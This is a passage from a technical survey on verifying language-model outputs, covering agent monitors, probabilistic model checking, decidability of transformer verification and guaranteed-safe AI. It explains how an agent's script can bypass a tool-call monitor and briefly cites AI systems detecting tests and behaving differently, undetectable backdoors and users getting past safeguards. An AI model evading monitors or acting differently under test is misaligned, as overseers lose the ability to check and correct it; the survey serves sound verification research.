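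Complete mediation often fails for ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues assume that VIGIL records all tool calls, but it cannot observe what happens inside a script that the agent runs. If the script contacts the payment provider directly to issue a refund, the monitor records only "run script". A shop can prevent this by giving the payment password only to the gateway and blocking other network connections from the agent's sandbox. Delegation is also a problem, because the monitor may record that a task went to another company's agent but cannot control that agent's actions.

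Some software reports an action only after starting it. Ferrando's AgenticRV distinguishes these reports from points where it can hold an action and wait for a decision. A monitor that receives only reports can alert someone or try to reverse a payment, but it cannot prevent one.

A monitor that checks every call can still allow a violation when two calls arrive at once. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to 100 euros per customer, and two calls arrive together, each refunding 80 euros to the same customer. If the monitor checks both before recording either, each appears to be within the limit, and the shop refunds 160 euros. The monitor must therefore check and record one refund before it checks the next.

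The shop also has to decide what happens to calls when the monitor fails. Letting them through would allow refunds without an identity check, so blocking them is safer for the identity rule. But if the monitor fails just after a refund, blocking all calls also blocks the log entry that the other rule requires.

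## Probabilistic model checking of text generation

Probabilistic model checking tries to compute the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that an unconstrained model's output will follow a rule for a given prompt. It represents the model's possible outputs as a Markov chain and calculates the probability of reaching a state with a certain label, such as "rule satisfied". When a mask enforces the rule, every finished output is valid, whether the satisfaction probability is 99 percent or 1 percent.

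### Prefixes as states

Each state of the chain is a prefix, the text written so far. Each possible next token gives a transition to a prefix one token longer, and the transition has the probability the model assigns to that token. A state contains the entire text so far, so the chain is Markov even though the model's next token depends on everything before it. The drawback is that different texts never share a state, so the chain is a tree that branches at every token.

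A tree has no loops, so a single pass from the ends of the outputs back to the start gives the answer. Let Φ(s) again be the future validity of a prefix s, the probability that an output starting with s will satisfy the rule. It is 1 for a complete output that satisfies the rule and 0 for one that breaks it. For every other prefix,

Φ(s) = Σ_v p(v | s) · Φ(s followed by v)

The value at the start of the text is the satisfaction probability.

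The full tree is far too large to build. With a vocabulary V and outputs of L tokens, it has about |V|^L leaves, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Software therefore keeps only the more probable tokens at each step and assigns the remaining probability to a state labelled "unexplored".

### A three-step tree

Suppose the shop's agent writes a plan of exactly three actions, each a single token, and the shop wants to know how often the plan obeys its refund rule. The model's first action is `verify` with probability 0.80 and `refund` with probability 0.15. After `verify`, it writes `refund` with probability 0.90. After those two actions, it writes `log` with probability 0.90 and `greet` with probability 0.05. The software prunes all other tokens.

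| Path | Probability | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| verify, refund, log | 0.80 · 0.90 · 0.90 = 0.648 | satisfied |
| verify, refund, greet | 0.80 · 0.90 · 0.05 = 0.036 | broken, no log entry |
| refund, then anything | 0.150 | broken, no identity check |
| verify, refund, then a pruned token | 0.80 · 0.90 · 0.05 = 0.036 | unknown |
| verify, then a pruned token | 0.80 · 0.10 = 0.080 | unknown |
| a pruned token at the start | 0.050 | unknown |

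The software doesn't need to expand the tree after an initial `refund`, because nothing can undo that violation.

The backward pass computes a lower bound on the satisfaction probability by giving unexplored states the value 0. The prefix "verify, refund" then has the value 0.90, "verify" has 0.90 · 0.90 = 0.81, and the start has 0.80 · 0.81 = 0.648. The backward pass computes an upper bound by giving unexplored states the value 1, which changes the three values to 0.95, 0.90 · 0.95 + 0.10 = 0.955, and 0.80 · 0.955 + 0.05 = 0.814. The satisfaction probability is therefore between 0.648 and 0.814, an interval whose width, 0.166, equals the pruned probability.

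Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove that this works for any property that the software checks on complete outputs:

explored satisfying probability ≤ true probability ≤ explored satisfying probability + pruned probability

The lower bound holds because each path in the tree is a real output of the model with its original probability. The upper bound holds because, at worst, every pruned output satisfies the property. Outputs that the software cuts off at a length limit count as pruned, but prefixes with an irreparable formatting error do not, because none of their continuations can be valid.

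The proof requires the software to leave the kept probabilities unchanged. If the software rescaled them at each step to sum to 1, the example would give a single figure of 0.80, which would not be guaranteed to be correct or even to be a bound.

### Why a zero doesn't rule out a violation

The same tree gives an interval for the probability of a violation, from 0.186 to 0.352. Suppose instead that the model has only a 0.004 probability of starting a plan with `refund`, and the software prunes every token with a probability below 0.005. The tree then contains no refund before an identity check, so the model checker returns a probability of 0 for this violation. But the model would still break the rule in at least one of every 250 plans on average.

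A computed violation probability of zero is a lower bound, and the upper bound is the pruned probability. The zero is therefore strong evidence of safety if 0.1 percent was pruned, but very weak evidence if 40 percent was. A nonzero result proves that the model can break the rule, however much of the tree is missing.

### How fast the tree grows

The table shows how many complete outputs a tree contains if the software keeps the same number of tokens at every step. The last two rows show how much of the model's probability the tree covers if the kept tokens have a total probability of 90 or 99 percent at each step.

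| | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens kept | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 3 tokens kept | 243 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
| 15 tokens kept | 759,375 | 577 billion | 3 · 10²³ |
| Coverage at 90% per step | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Coverage at 99% per step | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Longer outputs therefore make both the tree larger and the interval wider. Keeping more tokens at each step narrows the interval but makes the tree grow faster. If the kept tokens covered 99 percent of the probability at each step, the tree would cover only 37 percent after 100 tokens, which is a short reply for a chatbot. Real trees are often smaller than the table suggests, because most steps may have only one probable token.

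### LLMCHECKER

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, limit the tree with two numbers, α and k. At each step, their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has kept k tokens. With α = 0.9 and token probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and so on, it keeps three tokens and sends the remaining 0.05 probability to a terminal state. The user also supplies a function that assigns a whole number to each text, such as a score for how strongly the text leans towards male or female terms. The model checker Storm can then evaluate PCTL queries about this number.

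In one test, five models continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The table shows the size of the tree, the total time to build and check it, and the probability that the text leans male at some point.

| Model | States | Time | Leans male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 |
| Genstruct 7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 0.0224 |
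| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 |

The trees differ so much in size because some models spread their probability over many more tokens. Gemma 7B's zero is weak evidence about gender bias because, according to Gross and colleagues, the model didn't produce useful output for this prompt.

The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the bounded tree. With α = 0.8, a tree five tokens deep may cover as little as 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the model's probability, and even less if the limit k takes effect. The true figure for Mistral could therefore be anywhere from 3.65 percent to about 70 percent. The researchers don't report how much probability ended up in the terminal states, a figure that would have narrowed this range.

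Results of this kind are more useful when the lower bound is high. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma 7B produced a close match to the original with a probability of at least 33 percent, and Gemma 2B did so with a probability of at least 6 percent. The smaller model may still copy as much or more, because with α = 0.9 its tree may have left out 41 percent or more of the probability.

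### A planner with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a much smaller model, whose trees are manageable. It is a version of GPT-2 with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. It takes six features of a machine part, such as its geometry and surface finish, and generates a sequence of manufacturing steps. The features can describe 7,840 different parts. The model's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1 and 70 percent of the data.

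For each version, Spieker and colleagues built a tree for every part in the test set, 37,554 trees in total, and checked them with PRISM. They pruned tokens with a probability below 0.5 percent and paths with a total probability below 0.01 percent. One property, which came from manufacturing practice rather than the model's training objective, requires a plan to start with exactly one operation that shapes the part, followed by any operations that remove material, and then by any finishing operations.

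The table shows results for six of the versions, in percent. The last column is the share of parts for which the lower bound on the probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 90 percent.

| Training data | Greedy plans correct | Complete plans in the tree | Pruned | Parts certified for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 12.8 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 96.1 | 62.9 | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 99.7 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 25.2 |
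| 15 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 57.6 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 97.1 |
| 70 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 100.0 |

The last three versions all have perfect test accuracy, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. It was measured with greedy decoding, which never picks a token below the pruning threshold. If a factory sampled from the version trained on 15 percent of the data, on average 9.3 percent of its plans would leave the tree. Nobody has examined those plans, which aren't necessarily wrong. Similarly, the 42.4 percent of parts without a certificate may well get correctly ordered plans more than 90 percent of the time.

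From 10 percent of the training data onwards, the trees contain no misordered plans. Spieker and colleagues point out that this zero, like those described above, doesn't certify that the pruned plans are in order. When they tested the best version with a much lower threshold, 1.9 percent still remained unexplored. They attribute this to valid alternative plans, but their method can't show that, because they didn't examine those plans.

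The results also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For the versions trained on 30 and 70 percent of the data, at least 97 percent of parts kept their certificate at temperatures up to 1.0, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3. A certificate for one temperature therefore doesn't guarantee the same result at another.

### Refinement and counterexamples

When the interval is too wide, the software can add the most important pruned branches to the tree. In the refund example, it would start with the branch after `verify`, which has a probability of 0.080. Adding this branch would lower the upper bound from 0.814 to 0.734 if every plan in it broke the rule, or raise the lower bound from 0.648 to 0.728 if every plan satisfied it.

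Spieker and colleagues tested this on 50 parts per version, adding up to five branches in each of five rounds. For the version trained on 30 percent of the data, the median pruned probability fell from 4.8 to 3.5 percent. For the version trained on 1 percent, where the interval was widest, it barely changed, from 92.9 to 91.9 percent, because the model had spread its probability over a huge number of improbable plans.

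The tree also supplies counterexamples. The most probable violating path has the largest product of token probabilities, and therefore the smallest sum of −log p, so Dijkstra's algorithm can find it quickly as a shortest path. For the version trained on 1 percent of the data, the software found a plan with a probability of 0.35 percent that starts with grinding, a finishing operation, before anything has shaped the part. An engineer can read such a plan and judge how serious the mistake is.

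The same probabilities predict how well a factory would do if it sampled several plans and kept one that passes the order check. If a single plan passes with probability P, at least one of ten passes with probability 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰. For the weakest version at a temperature of 0.5, this rounded to 100 percent. But the chance that the ten plans included the correct one was only 56 percent, compared with 47 percent for the single greedy plan, so most of the benefit is in order rather than correctness.

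### Molecules

Spieker and colleagues tested the method on a larger vocabulary, the about 2,700 tokens of an 87-million-parameter GPT-2 model that generates molecules in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. They used the chemistry program RDKit to check each complete string, because a complete string can still describe an impossible molecule, such as one with too many bonds on an atom.

The trees for 200 short prompts had 13,150 states on average. Building one took about eight minutes on a laptop, and PRISM took another 43 seconds. For the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule in the tree, complete strings had an average probability of 24.8 percent and valid molecules 8.4 percent. About two thirds of the probability of complete strings therefore went to impossible molecules, which a check of the notation alone would not have detected.

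For the other 110 prompts, the trees contained no valid molecule. Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces one for these prompts, but this zero probability, too, holds only within the tree. Even for the 90 more successful prompts, about three quarters of the probability never reached a complete string, so the unexplored part could easily contain valid molecules.

Similar trees can reveal differences between chatbots that look equally safe in ordinary tests. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability four models give to harmful answers. The probabilities differed by up to two orders of magnitude, although none of the models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding.

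### Models that choose actions

The tree stays small if the model doesn't receive its earlier outputs as input. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let language models control an agent in a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The prompt describes only the current state. The software prompts the model for an action in the starting state, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm then checks the resulting Markov chain.

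In the game Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid of 16 cells without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The chain has at most 17 states, one for each cell and one for the end of the game, however long the game lasts. The probability of falling into a hole was 96 to 98 percent for four small open models and 18 percent for a program trained on the game by reinforcement learning.

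The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never fell in. But its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells, so the agent can't reach the goal. The chain's ten transitions are exactly what results if the model always answers "up". The agent starts in the top row, bumps into the edge and slides left and right forever. The safety property still holds, so detecting this failure would require a second query about reaching the goal.

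The results also depend on the software around the model. In a taxi game, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B never ran out of fuel, but its answers were unusable in two of the six states, a case for which the software has a default action. Gross and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they fixed the random seed to make the model give the same answer to the same prompt. All the probabilities in these chains therefore come from the game, not the model. With another seed, the model might choose differently in some cells and fall into the water more or less often.

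A shop could keep its chain small in the same way by giving the agent a summary, such as "identity verified, one refund not logged", instead of the conversation. The result would apply only to an agent that works from this summary.

### Searching the most probable outputs first

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute the same interval but always continue the search from the most probable prefix not yet processed. In the refund example, their software would expand "verify" (0.80), then "verify, refund" (0.72), then check the complete plan with `log` (0.648), and only then look at the plans that start with `refund`. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid interval. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer model runs to process all texts above a given probability.

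The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and outputs of at most 32 tokens. One task was to complete C and C++ code without introducing a known security flaw. The aim was to decide for each of 300 prompts whether the model avoids such flaws at least 90 percent of the time. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes, but 120 to 161 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

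### Comparison with plain sampling

The obvious alternative is to run the model many times and count violations. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 runs without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that it breaks the rule in at most about 1 percent of cases. With 3,000 such runs, the bound falls to about 0.1 percent. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of this bound, which gives about 3.7/n for n runs without a violation at the same confidence level.

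Sampling works for outputs of any length and needs no token probabilities, so a customer can use it with a model accessed through a provider's interface. Tree methods need the probabilities of all the tokens they keep, which generally limits them to open-weight models and to developers checking their own models.

Sampling often takes less computation as well. For the planner trained on 15 percent of the data, the tree shows that at most 9.3 percent of the plans for an average part are out of order. About 32 sampled plans without an error would support a similar bound at 95 percent confidence. But each sampled bound has a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so some would probably be wrong over thousands of parts, while the bounds from the trees are certain for every part.

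Wadhwa and colleagues compare their tree search with a sampling method that adds up the exact probabilities of the different outputs it has drawn and makes no use of statistics. They report that, with Gemma 3 12B, the tree search proved for 281 of 300 prompts that more than 10 percent of the model's continuations were toxic. The sampling method did so for only 52 and needed over three times as many model runs. A statistical test could need fewer runs than either. Suppose a model is toxic 70 percent of the time. Ten samples would typically include seven toxic ones, and if the true rate were 10 percent, seven or more would turn up less than once in 100,000 tests. Ten outputs of 32 tokens take at most 320 model runs, whereas the tree search used 595 on average. The advantage of the tree search over such a test is that its result is certain.

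Searching is clearly better than sampling when a violation is rare but consists of a few fairly probable texts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. If a model has a 1 percent chance of reproducing a passage this way, about 300 samples are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, and a reliable estimate of a 0.1 percent chance takes around 100,000. Beam search finds many of the near-copies directly, because a memorised text has a high probability at every step. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it found gave a lower bound of about 1 percent, which was 89 percent of the estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much computation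 as generating 20 samples.

Violations that can be worded in thousands of ways are harder for a tree search to handle. The shop's agent could promise a refund too early in so many ways that each sentence has a tiny probability, even if one conversation in fifty contains such a promise. A tree search would prune most of these sentences and give a probability close to zero, while a sample of 150 conversations would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one early promise.

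## What can be proved about the model itself

Each probability bound in the previous section applies to one prompt. A much stronger result would be a proof that a model follows a rule on every prompt, without a mask or monitor.

With ordinary sampling, it is usually impossible to prove that a language model will never break a given rule, because the claim is false. The model gives almost every text some probability, so it has at least a tiny chance of breaking almost any rule. Seeking a proof makes more sense for greedy decoding, for sampling from only the most probable tokens, or for a rule that tolerates a small probability of violations. It also makes sense for models that classify texts instead of writing them, and much of the theory is about these models.

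### Transformer encoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other positions. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and, in the simplest case, accepts or rejects it.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can determine if a given encoder accepts at least one input. Many verification tasks have this form. Suppose the shop trains an encoder to check records of its agent's actions and wants a proof that the encoder never accepts a record in which a refund comes before an identity check. A verifier would search for a record that breaks this rule but that the encoder accepts, and if no such record exists, the rule always holds for the records the encoder accepts.

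Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the question for all encoders. Their proof uses a puzzle in which the player fills a staircase with tiles, one in the first row, two in the second and so on. The puzzle fixes the first and last tiles and restricts which tiles may be next to or below each other. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether it has a solution. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers that reads a staircase row by row:

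1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. The third layer compares each tile with the tiles next to it and below it. For a tile in the third row, the one below is three positions further on.
3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position and accepts the staircase if it is a solution.

An algorithm that could determine whether this encoder accepts anything would also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

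The proof needs inputs of unlimited length and numbers precise enough to represent every position. It still works if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Real systems have a maximum input length and use a fixed number of bits for each number, and either limit makes the problem decidable. With a maximum length, an algorithm can try every input. With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so some parts of a very long accepted input can be removed without changing the result. If the encoder accepts at least one input, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length.

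A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. The problem is NP-complete when inputs have a maximum length. When the model's arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits but inputs can be any length, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

These are worst-case results, so a solver may still succeed on a particular small encoder. The hardness proofs assume that attention uses only the highest-scoring positions. Real transformers give every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is equally hard for them. The results also don't rule out incomplete methods, which can fail to confirm a property that holds. According to Sälzer and colleagues, all existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete.

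As the section on answer accuracy explained, for every Turing machine there is a language model that can simulate it by writing one token per step. A general method for predicting whether a model will ever write `refund(` would therefore also predict whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Capping the output's length removes this obstacle, but the verifier still has to cover all possible prompts.

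### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers. They read a text from left to right and summarise it in a vector h of fixed size, which each new token x updates:

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for state-space models too. The proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and test for zero. The state-space model reads a supposed run of such a machine and computes the counter values from its steps. For "add, add, subtract", it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It then checks that each step was legal, for example that the machine passed a zero test only when the counter was at zero. The model accepts exactly the runs in which the machine halts, so determining whether it accepts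 any input would solve the halting problem for Minsky machines.

The table compares transformer encoders with diagonal state-space models. In these state-space models, the gate scales each number in the vector separately and can depend on the current token.

| Assumption | Transformer encoders | Diagonal state-space models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited input and precision | undecidable | undecidable |
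| Unlimited input, bits grow with the logarithm of its length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Maximum input length | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | PSPACE-complete |

The third row measures running time against the maximum length. If running time is measured instead against the number of digits in that length, which is seven for one million tokens, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for encoders and PSPACE-hard for state-space models.

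A state-space model that stores its state in a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible states and is therefore a finite automaton. A model checker could in principle search these states, but a state vector of only 1,000 8-bit numbers has up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them. Alsmann and Lange prove that verifying state-space models is PSPACE-hard by translating LTLf formulas into such models. Verification is therefore at least as hard as determining whether any trace satisfies a given formula.

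### What an idealised transformer can recognise

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) prove in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that a certain class of transformers recognises exactly the languages that LTL can define. In these transformers, each attention step looks at exactly one other position, which in the basic version must be further to the left, and the model has no position embeddings.

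These are also the star-free languages, which one can build from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator for repetition. The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab and so on, is star-free because one can also define it without a star, as all strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, don't end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The language (aa)* is not star-free, because recognising it means checking whether the number of a's is even, which LTL can't do.

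The proof uses B-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compute a true-or-false value for each position. A program can combine values at the same position or fetch one from another position, as attention does. The shop's refund rule can be written as a B-RASP program, and the table shows its values for the trace "verify, refund, log, refund".

| Value | verify | refund | log | refund |
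|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identity check came earlier | no | yes | yes | yes |
| This is a refund without an earlier check | no | no | no | no |
| Every refund so far has a later log entry | yes | no | yes | no |

For the first row, the program searches back from each position for the nearest earlier `verify`. The second row combines the first with the current event. In the third row, a refund gives "no" and a log entry gives "yes". Any other event takes the value of the nearest earlier refund or log entry, or "yes" if there is none. The program accepts a trace if the second row contains no "yes" and the third row ends in "yes", so it rejects this one.

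The theorem shows that for every LTL rule, some choice of weights makes a transformer of this kind recognise the rule. It doesn't show that training will find those weights, and a trained model that has them for one rule may still fail to recognise another. Real transformers also spread their attention over many positions and have information about each token's position. With a common form of position information, even the idealised transformers can recognise more languages, including (aa)*.

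Conversely, every transformer of this kind has an equivalent LTL formula. One could therefore verify the transformer by checking the formula, although the formula may be exponentially larger. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because Sälzer and colleagues' encoders have access to the exact position of each token, however long the text.

### Learning an automaton from a network

If a network is too complicated to verify, one can try to learn a small automaton that behaves like it and verify that instead. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the target language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string it misclassifies.

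L* uses the answers to find which beginnings of strings must lead to different states. Suppose a network that classifies traces by whether they obey the identity rule rejects "greet, refund" but accepts "verify, refund". Then "greet" and "verify" must lead to different states. When the answers are consistent, the algorithm proposes an automaton, and each counterexample gives it more information.

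*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector. The network can answer membership queries directly, but not equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues therefore divide the network's possible vectors into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the one L* proposes. When the two automata disagree about a string, the software runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the software splits one.

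This method found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. In less than two seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. Another network was trained to recognise balanced brackets and classified all of about 44,600 examples correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

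Every counterexample is real, because the software checks it on the network. Agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence, since both can be wrong about the same string. Weiss and colleagues state that such agreement doesn't guarantee the learned automaton matches the network. The method also works poorly on networks that behave in complicated ways. For the email network, it ran out of time, and its last large automaton, with 134 states, classified the training examples hardly better than guessing would.

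### What an approximate equivalence test certifies

For a large language model, researchers usually replace the equivalence query by comparing the automaton with the model on random strings. If the two agree on 3,000 independent strings, the sampling bound from the previous section implies, with 95 percent confidence, that they disagree on at most about 0.1 percent of strings from the same source. If a model checker then proves that the automaton follows a rule, the language model breaks that rule on at most about 0.1 percent of such strings, with the same confidence.

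Testing the rule directly on 3,000 strings without finding a violation would give the same bound, but the automaton's bound also covers rules that nobody had thought of when the strings were drawn. Both bounds apply only to strings from the same source. For example, most random strings of letters and brackets are unbalanced, so an automaton that rejects everything would agree with a good bracket checker on nearly all of them. An attacker can also choose a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

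In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learn automata whose states also give the probabilities of the next symbols. Two texts lead to the same state if the model's next-symbol probabilities are similar after both texts and after every continuation possible for both. To keep the automaton small, they restrict GPT-2 with a mask and learn an automaton of only the restricted model. They test whether the two are equivalent on strings from random walks through the learned automaton.

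In one experiment, GPT-2 could write only digits, and Carrasco and colleagues compared 10,000 numbers from the model with 10,000 from the automaton. Statistical tests found no significant difference (p = 0.49 to 0.86). They conclude that the automaton is very accurate, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. In a second experiment, the model could use all 994 of its numeric tokens. The two sets of numbers looked alike when sorted into ten intervals (p = 0.76), but clearly differed when sorted into twenty.

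Small details of the mask can also change the result. Carrasco and colleagues let GPT-2 complete "The man was trained in" only with one of ten subjects, and kept the two most probable. These were medicine and engineering when each subject's first token began with a space, but art and mathematics when it didn't. The learned automaton therefore describes GPT-2 together with a particular mask and tokenization.

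### Regular-expression queries

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) describes a tool that searches a model's outputs for a pattern without learning an automaton for the whole model. A ReLM query consists of a regular expression, a language model, a decoding rule such as "use only the 40 most probable tokens", and a search order. ReLM translates the expression into an automaton over tokens and returns the matching strings that the model can generate under the decoding rule.

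One ReLM query for George Washington's date of birth searches all strings that consist of a month, a day and a year. A multiple-choice test would offer only a few dates, and a free answer might be hard to grade, such as "this day in 1732". GPT-2 XL's most probable answer was 4 July 1732, and the correct date, 22 February 1732, was among its top ten.

ReLM can search for the most probable strings first, as some of the tree methods in the previous section do. When the decoding rule excludes a token, ReLM discards every string that continues with it. This lets it search a pattern such as a ten-digit phone number, which has ten billion matches. In a test for memorised web addresses, ReLM found valid ones 15 times as fast as the best random sampling. Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated the experiment with a tenth of the samples and found a speed-up of about 10 times.

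If ReLM finishes a search without finding a match, the model provably can't write any matching string after the given prompt under the given decoding rule. The prompt can itself be a regular expression, so one proof can cover many prompts. But the proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the pattern. A match shows only that the model can write the string, which may be extremely improbable.

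Results on bias depended heavily on the query. Kuchnik and colleagues measured which subjects GPT-2 XL associates with men and women. With the standard tokenization and a fixed beginning of the sentence, the model favoured medicine and art for women, and computer science and engineering for men. When they allowed every tokenization and did not fix the beginning, it mostly favoured art for both. This happened because, after an unusual tokenization of "trained", the model favoured words that begin with "art", such as "artificial".

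### Proof as a route to AI safety

Some researchers want to make formal proof the basis of AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

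Dalrymple and colleagues write that a system can have a guarantee even if nobody understands its AI component, as long as the verifier can check that component's outputs. The proof need not be about the neural network, so the proposal can avoid the complexity results above. It resembles the plan checkers and gateways described earlier. Their suggested early applications include computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

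They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in dangerous systems. Testers can overlook failures, and a developer could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge building. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof, which bridge engineers rarely use.

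The main objection, which Andrew Dickson raised in 2024, is that the physical world is too hard to model. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this information must come from observation and that even a perfect theory of physics would not supply it. They give three replies to the general objection.

Their first reply is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks as plans get longer. The value of ε also needs justification, and justifying it from past observations has the same problem as testing, because future situations may differ from past ones. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list possible actions without probabilities,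 and that the verifier check all of them.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI system's own world model may also be as hard to inspect as the rest of its network.

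Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can examine explicit assumptions and monitor whether they hold while the system runs, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it can fail when a capable system optimises for them. Rules for a narrow task, like the shop's, are much easier to write, but they can still be wrong in the ways described in the section on translating requirements.

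*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive world model together with a simpler symbolic version of it. A verifier would work on the symbolic version while the agent keeps refining both and measuring how far they differ. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers measured this kind of error and guaranteed safe improvements to an agent's behaviour, but it presents the combined system as a research goal. The measured error also applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and an agent that learns to act differently may reach new ones.

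*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, or the evaluation or execution of plans, and can persist when the system learns from the results.
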